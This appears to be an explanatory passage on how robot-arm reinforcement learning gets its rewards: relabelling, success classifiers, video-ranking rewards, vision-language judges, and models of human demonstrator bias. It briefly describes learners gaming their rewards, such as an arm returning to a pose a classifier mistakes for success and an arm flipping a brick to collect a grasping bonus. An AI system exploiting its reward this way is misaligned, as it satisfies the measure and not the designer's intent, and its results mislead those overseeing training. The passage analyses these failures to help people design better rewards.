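$$r(s,g)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if state } s \text{ satisfies goal } g\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

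If the puck misses its target in a 50-step episode, every step has a reward of −1, whether the push was a near miss or far off. The program therefore stores a second copy of the episode with the puck's final position as the goal, and recalculates the rewards. The last steps of this copy have a reward of 0, so the arm learns to push the puck to at least that position. With enough copies, it learns to push the puck to many positions, including the ones the designer asked for.

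*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which introduced hindsight relabelling, reports that an arm learned to push, slide, and pick and place objects from sparse rewards alone, while the same algorithm without relabelling failed. The pick-and-place policy also performed well on a physical robot without further training. However, the researchers had started training for that task from favourable states, which made it easier. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) did not use such starting states, and relabelling alone then failed on one of the three tasks, apparently pick-and-place.

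Even with relabelling, the program still needs the object's position, because the reward in these tasks depends on whether the object is within 5 centimetres of its goal. Relabelling also works best when a failure at one goal is a success at another. If a puck stops in the wrong place, the arm can learn from that attempt how to reach that place, but it learns little about inserting a memory card from an attempt in which the card lands beside its slot.

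### A success detector and a person at the controls

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained physical arms with a sparse reward that comes from camera images. The study later appeared in *Science Robotics*. They avoided reward shaping because it is specific to each task, takes a long time to design and is not feasible at all for some complex tasks. Their procedure has four steps:

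1. An operator steers the arm to record about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around 5 minutes. These images train a classifier to recognise success.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The arm practises on its own. The classifier gives a reward of 1 when it detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the arm gets stuck or is heading for trouble.
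4. The learner updates the policy on batches of experience, half from demonstrations and corrections and half from the practice sessions.

The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. The demonstrations and corrections solve the exploration problem by giving the learner successful examples from the first batch, so it does not have to find them by chance.

One example is inserting a memory card into a computer motherboard. The arm starts from a random position within a few centimetres, and two cameras on its wrist provide the images. It makes 10 small movements per second for up to 10 seconds. Training took 1.5 hours. The arm spent 53 minutes of that making 32,000 movements, and the rest went to resets, pauses and computation. The finished policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts.

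Luo and colleagues compared their policies with policies trained to imitate people. For most tasks, the imitation policies trained on the same number of episodes, with a similar amount of human correction but no reward. The table shows some of the tasks.

| Task | Training time | Success by imitation | Success with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
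| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Car dashboard assembly, two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Timing belt assembly, two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Both methods learned the Jenga task from demonstrations alone, because a person cannot usefully intervene in it. A method that succeeds in all 100 attempts could have a true success rate of about 96%, but these results are remarkable for a reward with no intermediate bonuses.

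Without demonstrations or corrections, the arm failed every attempt at the three tasks the researchers tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of card insertions, 0% of dashboard assemblies and 100% of attempts to flip an object in a pan. The sparse reward therefore did not remove the need for human knowledge of the task, but people could supply that knowledge by moving the arm, which is probably easier than expressing it as reward weights.

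The policies also became faster than those trained by imitation, because the discount factor makes later rewards worth less. The card policy took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 for the imitation policy. With the γ of 0.97 used for this task, a reward of 1 received after 48 steps (4.8 seconds) is worth 0.23 at the start, and only 0.08 if received after 83 steps (8.3 seconds). This gives the learner a strong incentive to finish quickly without any bonus for speed.

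In tasks that involve grasping, Luo and colleagues still set one reward term by hand, a small penalty for operating the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing.

### When the detector is wrong

The classifier for the card task was 97% accurate, and the others were generally above 95%. Small error rates still matter because a learner sees many images per episode. If each image of an unfinished task independently had a 3% chance of passing as a success, about 95% of failed 100-step episodes would contain at least one false success. Real errors are not independent, since similar images tend to produce the same error. Most episodes are therefore less likely to contain a false success, but an arm that finds a pose the classifier mistakes for success can return to it every time. Popov and colleagues' arm exploited its reward in a similar way when it flipped a brick to collect the grasping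 bonus.

Luo and colleagues dealt with this by recording extra examples of false positives and false negatives where necessary and adding them to the classifier's training data. This is still trial and error, but the designer corrects a mistake by labelling images instead of changing a number, which helps when the mistake is easy to see but hard to describe in a formula.

The reward also depends on which cameras the classifier uses. The memory card classifier used the two wrist cameras, while the USB plug classifier used only a side camera, although the policy also had the wrist views. A classifier cannot detect a gap between plug and socket that its camera doesn't show. The visual judge in BIRD had the same problem with some camera angles.

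### Progress from the order of video frames

A success detector gives no guidance before the robot succeeds. A video of someone doing the task contains more information, because later frames usually show the task closer to completion. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) uses this ordering to learn a dense reward from videos without any record of the actions or object positions.

Their network gives each frame a score *u*. Training takes pairs of frames from the same video and adjusts the scores so that the later frame is likely to win:

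$$P(i \text{ comes after } j)=\frac{e^{u(i)}}{e^{u(i)}+e^{u(j)}}$$

The researchers convert the score *u* to a number between 0 and 1, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), which measures progress since the start. But the network was trained only on successful behaviour, so its scores for anything else can be arbitrary. In a maze experiment, it gave high scores to areas that did not appear in any demonstration, so a policy that maximised those scores would go to the wrong places.

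Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to distinguish frames of the demonstrations from frames of the robot's own attempts. If *D* is the probability it gives that a frame comes from a demonstration, the reward is

$$\hat r=\log p+\alpha\log\frac{D}{1-D}$$

Suppose α is 1 and the arm knocks the object into a strange position that looks like the end of the task, with *u* = 2. Progress alone would give a reward of −0.13. If the second network assigns a 90% probability that the frame is not from a demonstration, the reward falls to −2.32. An ordinary halfway frame with *u* = 0 and *D* = 0.5 has a reward of −0.69, so the arm gets more reward for behaviour that resembles the demonstrations.

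The trials used a physical xArm, a tabletop arm with five joints, and compared Rank2Reward with GAIL, an earlier method that uses only the second kind of network. Both methods learned to reach a point and push an object, but Rank2Reward pushed the object exactly to its goal, while GAIL left it 1.26 centimetres away. GAIL failed to learn to push around an obstacle, open a drawer or draw, and it left 60% of the objects on the table in a sweeping task. Rank2Reward learned all of these tasks, swept every object off the table, and needed under two hours of robot time even for the harder ones.

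Like many participants' rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study, this one ranks situations, so it has the same weakness in tasks that require going back for another object. Frames from different stages of such a task may look alike, in which case their order in the video no longer measures progress. Yang and colleagues assume that every demonstration progresses steadily towards the goal, which would not hold if a demonstrator fumbled and started again.

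One could instead use progress as a potential, so that the arm loses reward when its progress falls. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, but a language model wrote their progress measure as code that reads the simulator's state.

Yang and colleagues list further limits. Each task needs its own reward network and policy, changes in the background can mislead the second network, and videos of human hands look different from a robot's gripper. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) address the first limit by adding language. They train one reward model on a small set of demonstrations with instructions, and the model can then score a new variation of the task from its instruction alone. They first train the policy on the same demonstrations, and it then improves by practising with the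 learned reward. ReWiND adapted to new tasks twice as well as rival methods in simulation, and it improved pretrained policies for a physical two-armed robot fivefold. A fivefold gain could mean a final success rate of 25% or 95%, so the figure doesn't show how reliable the robot became.

### Learning from the robot's own successes and failures

Demonstrations show what success looks like but not how this particular robot tends to fail. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, learn a dense reward from the robot's own attempts, which someone has marked as successes or failures. The idea is to reward whatever is more common in successes:

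$$r_h(s,a)=r^{\text{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\operatorname{clip}_c\!\left(\log\frac{w_h^{+}(s,a)}{w_h^{-}(s,a)}\right)$$

Here *r*ᵒᵘᵗ is the sparse reward for completing the task, *w*⁺ is the share of successful episodes in which the robot took action *a* in state *s* at step *h*, and *w*⁻ is the same share for failed episodes. The clip keeps the logarithm between −*c* and *c*, and λ scales the added reward.

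Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 attempts to put a bowl on a plate and fails in 40. If the arm was lowering its gripper over the bowl at step 20 in 8 of the successes and 8 of the failures, that action adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, before scaling by λ. If it was moving towards a drawer at that step in 1 success and 20 failures, that action adds log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, before the same scaling. Both values come from counts of attempts, so nobody has to specify which objects matter to the task.

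In practice a robot never sees the same image twice, so counting does not work. Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to tell steps of successful episodes from steps of failed ones, and its output gives the ratio directly. They keep updating the classifier as the robot makes new attempts.

They prove that the added reward does not change the goal when actions have predictable results. An action that never occurred in a successful episode receives the lowest possible bonus, −*c*, so an arm that leaves the routes that have led to success gets that minimum at every step until it rejoins one. Staying on a successful route gives at least as much reward per step and ends with the task reward, so no failing policy can receive more reward in total than a successful one. The proof needs predictable results because it assumes that what worked once will work again. If an arm throws a block into a bin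 by luck, the throw enters the record of successes even if it would miss nine times out of ten.

The experiments also depart from the theorem by using one classifier for all steps of an episode, whereas the proof compares actions at the same step. An arm could then linger in a state that is common in successes, as in the hovering example. But unlike a hand-written bonus, the learned reward for lingering falls as each failed attempt is added to the record of failures.

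The physical tests used a WidowX arm with six joints and a policy that had already learned from more than 60,000 recorded demonstrations of other tasks and scenes. The robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. A person signalled when it succeeded. With the learned reward, the policy succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on each task, measured in sets of 20. With the sparse reward alone, it needed far more practice on the cloth task and did not improve on the other two.

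In simulation, the method about halved the practice a large pretrained policy needed to reach 90% success on four kitchen tasks. Penalising behaviour typical of failures helped, and the more failures the comparison set contained, the faster the arm learned.

Like the algorithms that adjust shaping rewards, this method needs some early successes, because until it has them all actions receive the same minimum bonus. A pretrained policy usually provides them, but demonstrations can if there is no such policy. But with 200 demonstrations on two simulated tasks, the method did no better than GAIL, probably because the demonstrations already made clear enough what success looks like.

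### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can already recognise an open drawer, so it could score a robot without examples of the task. The earliest methods compared a camera image with a written description and used their similarity as the reward. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), one of several papers to criticise this approach, describes such scores as often noisy and inconsistent, and heavily dependent on how the designer words the task.

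*RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses a vision-language model to compare images instead. The program shows the model two images and the goal, and the model describes how well each image achieves the goal. A second prompt asks it to choose the better image based on that description. A separate network learns a reward from these choices, as networks in earlier work did from people's preferences. The vision-language model therefore doesn't have to score images on a consistent scale, and it isn't needed at every step of training.

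More recent systems train the model specifically to judge robots. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces VLAC, which was trained on general image-and-text data and recordings of robots and people. It estimates progress towards an instruction, and the same network can also produce the robot's actions. The training data include many mismatched instructions, so that the model learns to reject behaviour unrelated to the task. They also include examples in which progress stalls or reverses.

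On four physical manipulation tasks, VLAC raised success from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice episodes. The best results again came from combining the learned reward with some human help, such as guiding the robot during exploration, which made learning 50% more efficient and brought success up to 100%.

*RoboReward* (2026) tested the accuracy of such judges by comparing 22 models on recordings of real robots whose labels people had checked. A model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. More accurate models also led to better policies, both in simulation and on a physical robot. This matters because checking a judge against recordings takes far fewer resources than training a robot with it.

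The models' main weakness in these tests was that their accuracy varied widely between types of robot and between scenes. Even small errors in the reward could noticeably affect learning. A laboratory with an unusual gripper or new objects therefore can't rely on a model's average score and has to test the model on recordings it has labelled itself. *RoboReward* also leaves longer tasks with several stages to future work, although hand-written rewards are hardest to balance for these tasks.

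A reward learned from a robot's own successes and failures may work better than one from a general-purpose model. Tsao and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, without further training, to estimate progress from video frames. On simulated kitchen tasks, policies trained on those estimates ended with lower success rates than policies trained on the learned reward. Models trained specifically to judge robots might have done better, and several have appeared since. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites Robometer, which learns from comparisons between whole attempts, and Robo-Dopamine, which targets high-precision manipulation.

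### Short-sighted and optimistic teachers

Someone who demonstrates a task or compares two videos doesn't set reward values, so they can't make the mistake of paying too much for a grasp. But the learning algorithm has to assume something about how their behaviour relates to what they want. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often:

$$P(\text{choice})\propto e^{\beta\, r(\text{choice})}$$

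Inverse reward design makes the same assumption about the designer, and β again measures how reliably the person chooses well.

Setting β too high makes the robot trust a mistaken answer too much. Suppose the robot considers two possible rewards equally likely. Option A is better by 1 under the true reward, and option B is better by 1 under the other. The person picks B by mistake. With β = 1, the robot now gives the true reward a probability of 27%. With β = 5, it gives it less than 1%, because it assumes the person would rarely make that mistake. It then needs further correct answers to recover.

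In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the errors are systematic. They simulated teachers who gave demonstrations in small grid worlds. Some teachers gave too little weight to later rewards, some paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, and others were too optimistic or pessimistic about the chance of good outcomes. The learner either assumed β = 1 or estimated β from a few tasks where the teacher's goal was known.

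Estimating β led to better rewards with short-sighted teachers and with those who focused on intense moments, but not with optimistic ones. Short-sighted behaviour often looks like a noisier version of sensible behaviour, so a lower β describes it fairly well and makes the learner suitably cautious. Optimism can look like a different preference. A teacher who underestimates the risk of slipping may walk right beside a hazard, and the learner may then conclude that the hazard isn't very bad, which no value of β can correct. Even where estimating β helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the teacher's exact bias.

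They also ran a small study in which seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations, while the comparisons were nearly perfect and needed no correction. This suggests that preference-based methods have an advantage when a robot is hard to steer, but the study does not show that people would compare long videos of a robot arm as accurately. The participants, like those in several earlier studies, were also following a goal the researchers had given them.

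### What demonstrators leave out

Demonstrators can also fail to show something they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The demonstrator concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. A standard algorithm infers that the distance to the laptop doesn't matter.

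Their method assumes that a feature's value should be similar in every demonstration if the person pays attention to it, and should vary if they don't. The program compares each feature's variation with the variation expected in either case. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations, which can show whether the person was indifferent to the feature or merely distracted. It also gives each demonstration more weight when learning about the features that the demonstrator was attending to.

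Twelve people tested the requests on a physical Franka arm. They knew all four goals from the start: keep the cup upright, keep it low, stay away from the laptop and stay away from people. The robot asked for more demonstrations either without explanation, after showing what it had learned so far, or by naming the feature. The table shows how three further demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst available paths.

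| What the robot did before asking | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave no explanation | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature gave a statistically clear but small advantage. Surprisingly, further demonstrations without that hint made the learned reward slightly worse, even though the researchers had just reminded everyone of all four goals. Watching the robot's mistakes did not help people correct them either.

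In the physical experiment, the researchers told the robot which feature to name, so they did not test whether the program could find the gap on its own, although it did so in simulation. They also supplied the initial, incomplete demonstrations, so the results do not show how often people leave out something important when they demonstrate a task on their own.

### Correcting biased labels

If learning a reward moves human error into the labels, one could try to find and discount the bad labels. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this for preference data, though its experiments use language models answering questions, not robots. Serena Booth, who led the Hungry Thirsty study, is a co-author.

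A language model estimates the probability *b* that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice between two answers. The learner then uses a separate β for each choice:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-b)}}$$

The threshold θ sets how likely bias must be before a choice loses influence, and *k* sets how sharply that influence falls. With θ = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias has a β of 0.95, while one with an 80% probability has a β of 0.05 and hardly affects the reward.

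Horter and colleagues used questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The model answered correctly 42% of the time before training, about 2% after training on these labels with a fixed β, and 68% after training with the adjusted β. The correction worked only for biases that the judging model could recognise. Where the judging model's accuracy was below 55%, performance improved by at most one percentage point.

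The labels were simulated to imitate biased people, and every question had a known correct answer. Robot demonstrations seldom come with such labels or answers. To adapt the method, someone would have to describe the biases in judgements of robot behaviour well enough for a model to detect them. Overrating partial progress would be an obvious candidate, but a single comparison between two videos may not reveal it.

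### How many human hours?

Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies for about 24 hours in total, or two hours each. A person spent about five minutes collecting images for the classifier and a few more giving demonstrations, then supervised much of the training. These figures leave out the time needed to build the set-up, choose cameras, program a safe controller and write scripts that reset the task. Luo and colleagues call reward shaping time-consuming but did not time anyone doing it, so the time saved over hand tuning remains unmeasured.

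Learned dense rewards reduce the need for human guidance, but they still require supervision. In the WidowX experiments, someone had to watch each attempt and signal success. Methods that start from human corrections still need similar amounts of help. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, starts each of its five physical tasks with 20 successful demonstrations and then relies on corrections made with a 3D mouse.

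The best measured reduction in human effort is relative to other methods that keep a person in the loop. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its reward during training whenever a person intervenes, so one correction influences many later steps. Across six physical manipulation tasks, it required 28.0% less human effort than strong competing methods, and its performance fell 47.6% less when conditions changed after training.
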